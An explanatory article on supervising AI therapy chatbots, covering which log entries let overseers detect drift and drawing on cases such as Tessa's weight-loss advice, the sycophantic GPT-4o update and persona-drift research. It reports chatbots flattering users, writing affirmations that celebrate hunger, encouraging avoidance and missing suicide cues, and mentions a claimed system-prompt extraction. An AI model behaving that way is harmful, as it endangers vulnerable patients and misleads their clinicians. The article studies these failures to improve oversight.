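# Human oversight of AI therapists: who reads the logs and how changes in behaviour are detected

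## Who supervises an automated therapist, and what its logs show

An automated therapist, also called a therapy chatbot or AI coach, is software that holds therapeutic or coaching conversations with patients. Most current products run on a large language model. Some are used alone, and others between appointments with a human therapist. Grow Therapy, which has more than 25,000 providers in its network, runs a coach of the second kind. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) draws on 350,000 of that coach's conversations.

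The people who oversee an automated therapist have to notice when a single conversation goes wrong, and also when the software as a whole starts to behave differently from the version the clinic approved. An unintended change in the software's overall behaviour is called drift, whatever its cause. The two jobs need different evidence because, as *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* points out, checking individual conversations as they happen cannot show whether the system works as intended across thousands of them. Both jobs start from the log, the stored record of a conversation.

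### One conversation

In an invented case, the clinical director of a small service, the senior clinician responsible for its quality and safety, opens a log on a Wednesday morning. At 23:14 the night before, a patient with panic disorder had written that the thought of taking the bus to work the next day, as she and her therapist had agreed, was making her feel sick. The software replied kindly that she knew her own limits and that the bus would still be there next week. She thanked it and logged off at 23:26. The log shows no flag, the mark that software puts on a conversation it rates as risky or poor so that a person will look at it.

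A filter that searches for talk of suicide would not flag this exchange. A cognitive behavioural therapist would see a problem, because the reply excused the patient from the bus ride, which was the treatment. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) treats panic partly through exposure, in which the patient enters the feared situation and learns that she can bear it.

The director needs enough information in the log to tell whether this was one poor reply or how the software now answers everybody. That seems to require at least six kinds of entry.

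- The messages, in full and from both sides, with links to the same patient's earlier conversations. Without the patient's half, nobody can judge whether a reply fitted. Without the earlier conversations, nobody can tell one bad evening from a month in which the software talked her out of every task.
- The time of each message. A reviewer who lacks it cannot line up a change in the replies with a software update, or work out how long a patient in distress waited for a person.
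- The version of the foundation model (the general-purpose language model underneath) and of the system prompt (the standing instructions that the supplier gives the model before each conversation). If these are missing, the director cannot say whether last month's software would have replied in the same way, and cannot pull out the other conversations that the same version held. For drift this entry matters most. It is probably also the easiest to leave out, since no clinician needs it to follow the conversation.
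- The flags, with a record that the check ran even when it found nothing. Otherwise a blank may mean that the conversation passed, or that the check was off that night.
- Any escalation, meaning a handover from the software to a person or a crisis service. A hotline number on a screen and a call that a clinician answered are very different events, and without this entry nobody can judge whether a patient at risk reached anyone.
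- What people did afterwards: who opened the log, when, and what they decided. Without it, a conversation that a colleague read and accepted looks the same as one that nobody read.

Even a complete log lacks the treatment plan. The director knows the reply was wrong because the therapist's notes list the bus ride as that week's task. A reader with only the log might well have called the reply supportive. The patient's health record can also be incomplete. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a guide to software that clinicians themselves use, warns that decisions influenced by generative AI may be hard to trace in that record.

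### How services supervise human therapists

Clinics already have a way to check on therapists who see patients in private. Under NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* (2018), which covers England's public programme for anxiety and depression, each therapist has at least an hour of individual supervision a week with a trained supervisor who is not their line manager. The hour starts with the patients' questionnaire scores. Over several weeks it covers every open case, because therapists who choose which cases to discuss can leave out important ones. Supervisors also watch some of the sessions, live or recorded, for qualified staff as well as trainees. A named senior therapist oversees the supervision.

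The psychologist Robert Levenson notes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that many trainees have a supervisor who double-checks their work, but that this is rare once formal training ends.

When supervisors watch a recording, they often score it for fidelity, which is how closely the session follows the treatment as designed. A common instrument for CBT is the revised Cognitive Therapy Scale. *Cognitive Therapy Scale* (Blackburn, James and colleagues, 2001) defines a range for each item from 0, for no adherence to that aspect of the therapy, to 6, for adherence with very high skill. Adherence doesn't guarantee skill, since a therapist may pick the right technique and use it badly.

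The scores are less reliable than they look. In *Judging clinical competence using structured observation tools*, Roth, Myles-Hooton and Branson (2019) had six experienced raters independently score 25 video recordings of trainees' sessions. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree completely and close to 0 when a score depends almost entirely on who gave it. The figure was 0.424 for the Cognitive Therapy Scale, slightly lower for one newer scale and considerably lower for another. When a session was uneven, some raters averaged its quality and others scored its best or worst moment. When a trainee set up a technique well but aimed it at a side issue, some scored it high and some low. The rater who disagreed most was a temporary member of staff who had missed the team's regular consistency checks; without her the figure rose to 0.516. Because all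 the therapists were trainees, the scores probably covered a narrow range, which would have lowered the figure somewhat. Still, if one team scores an automated therapist's logs for March and another scores those for April, a fall in the average may reflect only the change of team.

Human clinicians drift too. *Therapist drift redux* (Waller and Turner, 2016) defines therapist drift as failing to deliver treatments that clinicians have learned to deliver, or failing to deliver them adequately, even when they have the resources to do so. Waller's earlier *Evidence-based treatment and therapist drift* (2009) describes the usual form as a shift from "doing therapies" to "talking therapies". The patient's anxiety makes the therapist anxious, so the therapist shrinks the task or soothes the patient. Both feel better for the rest of the hour, but the disorder does not improve. A transcript of such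 a session would look much like the conversation about the bus.

Therapists are badly placed to notice this in themselves. In studies that Waller and Turner review, the great majority considered their skills well above average. Supervisors do not reliably correct the error, since they rate their own supervisees higher than independent judges do, and even higher than the supervisees rate themselves. Supervision can also depart from expert guidance on how to run it, and *Conceptualising and managing supervisory drift* reports that surveys have consistently found this among both supervisors and supervisees. Waller and Turner argue for long-term monitoring with objectively scored recordings, perhaps throughout a career, though they admit that this is expensive. They also call the evidence that supervision makes therapy more effective very limited, so it should not be treated as a proven model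 for software.

### What carries over to software

Much of the supervision given to human therapists would also work for an automated one, including a fixed weekly slot, a review of outcome scores before anything else, coverage of all patients and a named person in charge. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) proposes modelling AI oversight on clinical supervision. Recording is also easier, because software can store every conversation, while a human therapist has to arrange recording session by session. Patients on the same version are all talking to the same therapist, so one patient's log is evidence about the treatment the others receive, whereas a recording of one human therapist reveals very little about a colleague's work.

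The shared version is also the main danger, because a fault in it reaches every patient at once, whereas a therapist whose work gets worse harms only his own patients. More than half of the providers in Grow Therapy's network, some 12,500, have at least one client who uses the coach. A bad update could affect those clients before the next weekly meeting unless the company released it in stages.

Correcting an automated therapist also differs from correcting a human one. A supervisor changes how a human therapist works by talking to her, and is partly responsible for looking after the therapist's state of mind. Discussing an automated therapist in a review meeting doesn't change how it behaves. Somebody has to edit the prompt, replace the model or rebuild part of the product, and that person usually works for the supplier, the company that builds or runs the software. One advantage over supervising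 a person is that an engineer who has kept the old version can often restore it.

### Who may check

Four groups of people have some claim to look. The table shows what each can typically do, though contracts and national rules vary.

| | Can see | Can change | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's quality staff | Conversations from all customers, with versions and flags | The prompt, the model and the flagging rules, through the engineers | The product |
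| Clinical director | The logs or summary figures that the contract grants for the service's patients | Whether the service uses the software, for which patients, and how staff review it | The quality and safety of the service |
| Treating clinician | Own patients' conversations and alerts, alongside the treatment plan | A patient's access to the software, and the rest of that patient's treatment | The care of that patient |
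| Regulator | What the supplier files, and reports of harm | Whether the product may stay on the market, and on what terms | Protection of the public |

At Grow Therapy, only designated quality staff and the client's treating provider may read conversations, to protect privacy. A separate language model monitors each chat live. If it detects signs of a serious safety concern, the system pauses the chat, displays crisis resources and notifies the treating provider, who decides whether to restore access. Providers can also read their clients' conversations on a control panel and switch the coach off. Switching it off protects that client, but the same version keeps running for everyone else. A clinical director in neither group would have to rely on summary figures, which probably wouldn't reveal the bus conversation.

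*How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools* holds that clinicians remain accountable for decisions about care even when software informs those decisions. If the same rule applies to automated therapists, the treating clinician bears heavy responsibility despite seeing only a handful of patients and being unable to change the prompt. Regulators are even further removed. The guide notes that many consumer chatbots fall outside the oversight of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that postmarket monitoring, the collection of safety and performance data once a product is in use, remains limited even for regulated products.

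The National Health Service (NHS) in England has tried to assign the job to a formal post. Two standards cover the safety of health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that both require the organisation to nominate a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk management. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists the ways the product might harm patients, the controls against each and the risk that remains. The log contributes to the clinical safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe to release. DCB0160 covers mental health settings, and NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) extended it to medical devices. A service that deployed an automated therapist under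 these rules would therefore have one officer on its own staff and another at the supplier. Both hazard logs could list "replies that encourage avoidance", with a weekly reading of conversations as the control.

Neither officer has to do that reading. The duties that NHS England lists concern hazards, evidence and documents. They include a log of safety incidents throughout the product's life, but the bus conversation would enter it only if somebody had already recognised it as an incident. NHS England concedes in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that the current standards do not adequately address the risks of artificial intelligence. The eleven focus groups it held in 2025 also wanted stronger monitoring after a product goes live and better enforcement. NHS England's introductory guide calls compliance mandatory, but the review explains that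 health bodies must for now only "have regard to" the standards, and that future revisions will probably use newer powers to compel compliance. The consultation on those revisions closed on 11 September 2026, so the post may soon change.

### In the loop and on the loop

Debates about oversight tend to distinguish a human "in the loop", who reviews or approves each output, from a human "on the loop", who watches quality measures, flagged cases and samples while the software runs on its own. Grow Therapy's coach has a human on the loop. Requiring a clinician to approve each reply in a live chat would have left the patient waiting at 23:14.

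The American Academy of Arts and Sciences uses "human in the loop" differently. Where the software counts as therapy, it describes the human as a licensed clinician who prescribes it, monitors its effectiveness and manages adverse events. A clinician could do all of that without approving each message, so two people who both insist on a human in the loop may want different kinds of oversight. Among the academy's contributors, the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman always wants a human in the loop. The law professor Hank Greely answers "it depends" and puts the burden of proof on those who promote the software. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team kept human monitors on its trial of an automated therapist called Therabot, would tie the amount of oversight to the evidence of safety and efficacy, and judged that no generative system was yet ready to work alone.

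There are four broad views on how much checking is enough. The first is that a clinician should read every conversation. The second is that software should screen every conversation, while clinicians read the ones it flags and a sample of the rest. The third is that clinicians should read closely at the start and less as the record of safe conversations grows. The fourth is that somebody independent of the clinic and the supplier must also check, whatever those two do.

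## How a therapy chatbot's behaviour changes after release

How much checking is enough depends partly on how the software can change, how quickly, and whether anyone at the clinic would find out. The supplier may rebuild part of the product, or the company behind the foundation model may update the model. A member of staff may edit a prompt, a document or a threshold without thinking of the result as a new version. The chatbot's behaviour can also change when nobody has edited the software, such as late in a long conversation or when a new group of patients starts using it.

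### The supplier rebuilds part of the product

Tessa was a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built it, and the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, paid for the work. The version the team tested was rule-based, so it could only pick from a limited set of replies written in advance by people. The team chose this design because they thought AI was not ready for people with eating disorders. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), a public-radio report by Kate Wells, gives the fullest account of what happened next.

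The company Cass ran Tessa for NEDA as a free service. In 2022 Cass made what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, calls a "systems upgrade", which included an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI. Tessa could now compose answers that nobody had written or approved.

The first known complaint dates from October 2022. Monika Ostroff, who runs an eating disorders association in Massachusetts, had screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose fruit over an "unhealthy snack". NEDA passed them on and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws says the line was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team never wrote it. Both could be right if somebody else added it to the script, and a stored history of edits would have shown whether that happened. Rauws also describes an incident in early 2023 involving the generative feature. He says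 NEDA reported it and Cass fixed it right away. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says she doesn't know which incident he means.

That spring NEDA closed its telephone helpline, which had run for more than 20 years and had taken about 70,000 contacts in the previous year, and began to promote Tessa. In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the field who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked the chatbot how it supported people with eating disorders. It mentioned healthy eating habits. When she asked for more, it gave her a weekly weight-loss target, a daily calorie limit and a target calorie deficit. A weight-loss app might give anyone the same advice, but a focus on losing weight reinforces an eating disorder.

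Maxwell described the exchange on Instagram. She said NEDA officials first called her claim a lie, then deleted their post after she sent them the screenshots (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tried Tessa herself and got similar answers. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

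The charity and the company still disagreed about who had allowed the change. WYSU quotes an email to the American public broadcaster NPR in which Thompson wrote that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Rauws said the change was part of NEDA's contract. Connecticut Public's *Eating disorder helpline takes down chatbot after it gave weight loss advice* notes that both have apologised. Thompson's and Rauws's statements could both be true, because a contract can permit upgrades in general without the customer being told about a particular one. A clinical director who wants to avoid NEDA's position would need a clause that requires the supplier to announce each change beforehand and lets the service refuse it.

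In every recorded incident, someone outside Cass reported the problem. So few people knew about the upgrade that, the day after Tessa was taken down, Morris still described it as a program with a limited number of responses.

Yet Tessa's logs should have made this change unusually easy to find. When software may send only approved replies, a simple script can check every outgoing message against the approved list and detect a change without a clinician reading anything. The script would have caught the diet advice if Tessa composed it, but not the line about snacks if, as Rauws says, that line was prewritten. A product that has run on a large language model from the start has no approved list, so its overseers have to judge whether the replies are good.

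### The foundation model changes underneath

A therapy chatbot that runs on another company's model can start behaving differently even if its supplier changes nothing. The best-documented example comes from ChatGPT, a general assistant that many people confide in. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

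The updated model was sycophantic: it agreed with users and flattered them when a therapist would have questioned them. OpenAI admitted in its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

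Part of the cause was how OpenAI trains its models. During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

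Before the launch the company had run several kinds of test:

- Its standard test sets, including those on behaviour, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and with questions on high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- Expert testers, who chat with each new model to get a feel for it, had worries about its tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy.

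None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although the company's model specification already discouraged it, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). OpenAI trusted its good test figures over a vague unease among its testers, and now calls that the wrong decision. The user trial was probably the least suitable test for detecting sycophancy, because people tend to like being agreed with. Waller describes the same problem in therapist drift, where patient and therapist both feel better after a session that avoided the hard task.

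OpenAI watched early use for two days and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update beforehand because it expected users to notice little difference.

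The episode shows why a log has to include the exact model version and the text of the system prompt. Someone who confided in ChatGPT that spring would have been talking to the old model on 23 April and the new one on 26 April. Early on 28 April she would probably have had the new model with a revised system prompt, and by 30 April she would have had the old model back. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so a log that stored only the name would show none of these three changes.

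Companies that sell access to foundation models often let a supplier stay on a fixed, dated version, which protects it from surprises of this kind. They eventually retire old versions, so the supplier still has to move, but it can choose when to test the new model and can tell its customers about the change. A clinical director would know of either kind of change only if the supplier told them. Otherwise, the change would appear as a shift in tone across many patients' conversations, starting on a single date. A filter for talk of suicide would miss most of this shift, just as it would miss the conversation about the bus.

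### The model behaves differently in a long conversation

A chatbot's behaviour can also change within one evening, without any version number changing. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Assistant Axis* and call it persona drift, meaning that a model slips out of the helpful, professional character its developers trained it to keep. They did the work under two research programmes, one of them run by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

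To measure it they looked inside three models whose internals anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while it writes a reply. The researchers told each model to play 275 characters, from editor to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. They then subtracted the average across the characters it had fully adopted from the average when it was behaving as its ordinary self:

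Assistant Axis = mean activations as the default assistant − mean activations across the characters played

The result is a direction, or axis, in the model's internal space. Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis gives a single number for how close the model is to its usual character. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end of the axis made the models more likely to take on other identities, and some invented human life stories.

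Next they had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations, where the user was working through emotional problems, and in philosophical ones about AI itself. This happened in all three tested models, whichever of three other models played the user.

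The model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written, rather than on a slow drift over the conversation. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model stayed in character when asked practical questions but moved away from it after emotional disclosures or demands that it reflect on itself. In another test, after a user had talked Qwen into playing a criminal, a run of ordinary how-to questions brought it most of the way back. A therapy model might therefore go astray while a patient describes a trauma and look normal again when she asks how to fill in a worksheet, and someone who read only the last few messages would miss the change.

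It is less certain whether the movement does harm. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a character to play and then asked it a harmful question, it was more likely to comply the further it had moved from its usual self. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. But the questions were about topics such as ransomware, and some characters far from the assistant were harmless. The evidence on vulnerable users consists of a few example conversations. In one, a simulated user who had confided a traumatic experience gradually withdrew from other people, and Qwen promised to stay with the user forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Anthropic adds in its summary that Llama had gradually become a romantic companion.

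The researchers also tried a remedy, which they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h stands for the activations, v for the axis and τ for a floor. The formula adds back the shortfall when the projection ⟨h, v⟩ is below the floor; otherwise the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Capping cut harmful replies to a set of manipulative prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on general tests, including one of emotional intelligence. When the team replayed the two conversations with the cap on, both models suggested contact with other people. The team had also used its worked examples to confirm its choice of settings, so those examples are a weak test of capping.

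The figures may not apply directly to a clinic, because the users were simulated, the models were well behind the best of their time, and none had a system prompt, which any therapy product would have. But a system prompt may help less than a supplier hopes. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models followed a character described in the prompt less and less closely within a few turns, because their attention to the prompt weakened as the conversation grew.

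*Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) acknowledges a similar weakness in ChatGPT, whose safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that goes against the safeguards after many more messages. OpenAI attributes the problem to the length of the conversation, whereas the experiments with simulated users suggest that the content of the latest message is responsible. Therapy conversations often get longer and more emotional at the same time, so a clinic's logs would rarely show which of the two was the cause.

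The problem seems to have shrunk since. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later claimed that an updated GPT-5 was over 95 per cent reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 per cent. If both figures are shares of safe replies, they must come from different tests, because a rate of 95 per cent cannot rise by half. The second set of tests was deliberately difficult. OpenAI made both measurements itself, and without a starting point, a gain of 50 per cent could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90.

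The same announcement describes short notes that carry safety concerns from one conversation into the next, because a worrying message may look harmless without last week's messages. Grow Therapy's coach has had a related fault in its memory window, which is the amount of earlier conversation the model can use.

This kind of change is not announced because nobody has altered the model. The fault may have been present at release, and short test conversations would miss it both then and later. To find it in the logs, a reader needs whole conversations, so that early replies can be compared with later ones or with those that follow a painful disclosure. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model's position on the axis could be monitored in real time, but this requires access to the model's internals. A supplier that rents a closed model from another company usually receives only the text.

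### The patients change

Software can also get worse because its users are no longer the people it was made for. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains this problem for systems that learn from clinical data. Dataset shift occurs when such a system underperforms because the data it receives in use differ from the data used to develop it.

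One example is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a maker of health record software, to score patients' risk of sepsis and alert staff when the score was high. When Covid-19 arrived, many patients had fevers without bacterial sepsis. In April 2020 the hospital's committee for clinical AI switched the alerts off.

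The nurses had noticed the problem first. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the letter and chaired that committee, recalls in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that they reported alert levels that "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after it admitted its first Covid-19 patient.

Singh, with Wong, Cao and colleagues, later checked the nurses' impression in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), which compared the third week before each health system's first Covid-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent, yet total daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The nurses were right that alerts had increased, but the study did not measure whether the model had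 become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

Finlayson and colleagues list many subtler causes, such as a merger that brings in rural patients, a new record system, or a celebrity's diagnosis that sends people with few symptoms to the doctor. For each cause, they say a governance committee should track the figures and frontline clinicians should report when the software's output stops matching their own judgement.

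Newer studies suggest it is hard to predict which changes will matter. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to build a model that predicts death in hospital, and simulated its use over time. Their monitor detected no shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive version of a common heart test, but it did detect one when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests. For patients with respiratory disease, the model's score for ranking patients who died above those who survived fell by 0.12, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A comparison over the whole pandemic period showed no shift, but a moving 14-day window detected one in April 2020.

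Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in everyday use at one large healthcare organisation. None of them kept the performance it had shown in validation, even though the developers changed neither the models nor the thresholds during the study. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual outcomes, was often the first to decline. The decline was more strongly associated with changes in how and when staff entered data than with changes in the patients. Missing and late data gave an early warning, whereas outcome data arrived too slowly to do so. The sample is small, but it suggests that worsening performance shouldn't always be attributed to changes in the patients. This kind of drift also seems familiar to people who work with such systems, since those interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*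 commonly described it.

All these systems turn data into a risk score or a prediction. An automated therapist produces conversation, so it is only loosely comparable. The safety model that reads the conversations and raises flags is much closer, because it does the same kind of job as the sepsis alert. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes dataset drift from concept drift. Dataset drift is a change in the inputs, as when a clinic that has treated only adults opens its chatbot to teenagers. Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, while the inputs keep their form. For example, if young patients start to use a harmless-looking word for self-harm, a safety model that learned the old vocabulary will not flag it.

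Michigan discovered the problem because too many flags annoyed the staff who had to deal with them. When flags become too rare, nobody complains. The logs would show a change in the patients' age, subjects, vocabulary or the hours at which they write, while every software version stays the same. Therapists and intake staff would probably notice before the supplier did, because they meet the new patients in person.

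### Someone edits a prompt, a document or a threshold

Some changes, such as edits to the system prompt, are too small to be called a release but can still have a large effect. OpenAI's repair on the Sunday night in April 2025 was an edit of this kind, and it softened a model's behaviour for many users before the company had restored the old model. Such edits can also do damage. A supplier that adds "be warm and validate the patient's feelings" to its prompt, perhaps after complaints that the software sounds cold, may get more replies like the one about the bus.

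Outsiders can rarely see the prompt. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the updated GPT-4o into revealing its prompt, and to have found differences from the later one that could explain the flattery. OpenAI attributes the flattery mainly to training. The company had changed the prompt to fix the problem, so some of the differences he saw may have been part of that fix.

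A chatbot's behaviour can also change when someone edits the documents it uses. Many chatbots search a library of texts, such as worksheets or a clinic's crisis instructions, and add the relevant passages to the prompt before the model replies. If a revised leaflet on panic says that patients may put off an exercise when they feel overwhelmed, the chatbot may tell a patient who dreads a bus ride that she can wait. The model version and system prompt in the log would be the same as the week before, so reviewers could trace the advice to the leaflet only if the retrieved passage was stored with the conversation. The clinic's own staff could well have made the change, and they may not know that the chatbot uses the leaflet.

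Changes to thresholds are probably the easiest to overlook, because they affect which conversations people see, not the conversations themselves. OpenAI explained in August 2025 that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content because its classifier, the model that rates messages for danger, underestimated how serious they were, and that it was tuning the thresholds. A therapy supplier might also raise or lower its thresholds. Suppose its safety model scores every conversation from 0 to 1 and flags those above 0.7. In one month, 200 conversations score above 0.7, and 120 of these score above 0.8. If an engineer raises the threshold to 0.8 to reduce the reviewers' workload, flags fall by 40 per cent although the patients are at the same risk. The clinical director could mistake the drop on her monthly chart for an improvement. If the log kept every conversation's raw score and the threshold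 applied to it, she could recount the month under the old threshold.

### The causes compared

The last column of the table draws on the cases above for changes to the product, the model and the patients. Its entries for long conversations and small edits are estimates based on who can see what.

| Cause | Speed | Trace in the logs | First likely observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier rebuilds part of the product | At once, for everyone on the new release | A new product version, if the log stores it; replies of a kind the old version could not give | Users or outside testers, unless the supplier announces the change |
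| The foundation model changes | Hours or days | A new exact model version, which the model's name may hide; a change of tone across many patients from one date | Expert testers before release, users afterwards |
| The model shifts in a long conversation | Within one conversation, and sometimes back again | No change of version; replies that differ late in the chat or after painful disclosures | Whoever reads the whole conversation, most likely the treating clinician |
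| The patients change | Usually months, but about three weeks in the spring of 2020 | No change of version; different subjects, vocabulary or hours in patients' messages, and more or fewer flags | Frontline staff |
| Someone edits a prompt, document or threshold | Minutes | None, unless the log keeps the prompt, the retrieved passages, the raw scores and the threshold; otherwise a sudden step in the number of flags or in one kind of advice | The person who made the edit, who may not see its effect; after that, a clinician who recognises odd advice |

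## The view that a clinician should read every conversation

Some changes in a chatbot's behaviour show only in the wording of its replies, and a reader who doesn't know the therapy may miss them. People who want a clinician to read every conversation base their argument on this.

People who hold this view worry about single replies. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist and first author of the Therabot trial, describes the risk in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025): "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back". One kind sentence about the bus undid a week's treatment for one patient, and no average across thousands of conversations would show it. A clinic that reads one conversation in twenty has a 95% chance of missing any particular bad one. If the patient was hinting at suicide, they may die before anyone can correct the mistake.

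Supporters of this view also hold that a licensed person must answer for care. The California Psychological Association and the state's association of marriage and family therapists made this case for Senate Bill 903, a bill to limit AI in psychotherapy. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), they argued that software lacks clinical judgment and ethical accountability, whereas therapists are licensed and answer to a state board. This argument alone does not show that a clinician must read every conversation, because a clinical director already answers for many sessions that she never saw. The usual reply is that she can rely on those sessions because a trained, licensed therapist conducted them.

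The best argument for having a clinician read every conversation with new software is probably that nobody yet knows which failures to look for. A filter misses problems its designers didn't think of, just as OpenAI's launch tests in April 2025 missed sycophancy because none of them measured it. A clinician who reads whole conversations may notice problems she wasn't looking for. This argument weakens as people learn how the product fails.

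### Three studies in which people read everything

Therabot, a generative chatbot built at Dartmouth College, provides the most direct evidence from therapy. Its randomised trial, published in 2025, had 210 adult participants, about half of them in the group that used the chatbot. People read all of Therabot's messages, but accounts differ on when. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) states that a human reviewed every message before the patient received it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes staff who monitored the responses and contacted patients after an inappropriate reply or an immediate safety concern.

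Therabot's messages seem more likely to have been reviewed after they were sent than before. Heinz says Therabot was available around the clock and could help with problems in real time, which would be difficult if each message had to wait for approval. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* says that Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work, personally monitored all the messages. One person could hardly have approved every message before it was sent.

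The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* that staff stepped in 15 times over a safety concern, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Only the 13 corrections clearly count against the chatbot, Therabot, because the other 15 cases may have been patients who needed a person. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, so if about 100 people used Therabot and it answered every message, staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. The counts don't show whether Therabot rarely made mistakes or staff let some through, and a reader watching for danger and medical advice might well have let through the reply about the bus.

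Alan, a health and insurance company based in Paris, has a chatbot called Mo that answers medical questions in its app. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports on three weeks in which a general practitioner (GP) had to rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes. If the GP gave a message the lowest of four ratings, the message was hidden from the patient and the GP had to take over. The GP could also stop Mo at any point, after which it never resumed. When the chat ended, the GP reviewed all of it and wrote to the patient to confirm the advice or add to it.

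Mo sent 1,265 messages in that time. GPs rated 45 of them poor and hid 3, and the study reports no harm from the hidden ones. The GPs judged 95 per cent of the 298 completed conversations good or excellent. A GP found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation, yet GPs rated no conversation dangerous overall. That supports the worry about single replies, because a score for the whole conversation can obscure a bad reply. The good scores need some caution, since the GPs who gave them were also supervising Mo, and Alan paid for the study. Lizée and colleagues warn that their sample may be too small to detect rare but serious problems.

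The closest supervision was in Boston, where Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested a diagnostic chatbot called AMIE between April and November 2025. Brodeur and colleagues had 100 patients chat with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat live, on a video call in which the patient shared the screen, with the physician's own camera and microphone off. The seven physicians who did this had been trained to stop a chat for any of four reasons:

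- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or somebody else
- significant emotional distress related to the chat
- potential for clinical harm, in the physician's judgement
- a request from the patient to end the session.

The physicians never stopped a chat. They spoke to the patient during a chat three times: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had referred to a past operation as if it were still to come. After each chat, the physician stayed on the call to answer questions and correct any errors.

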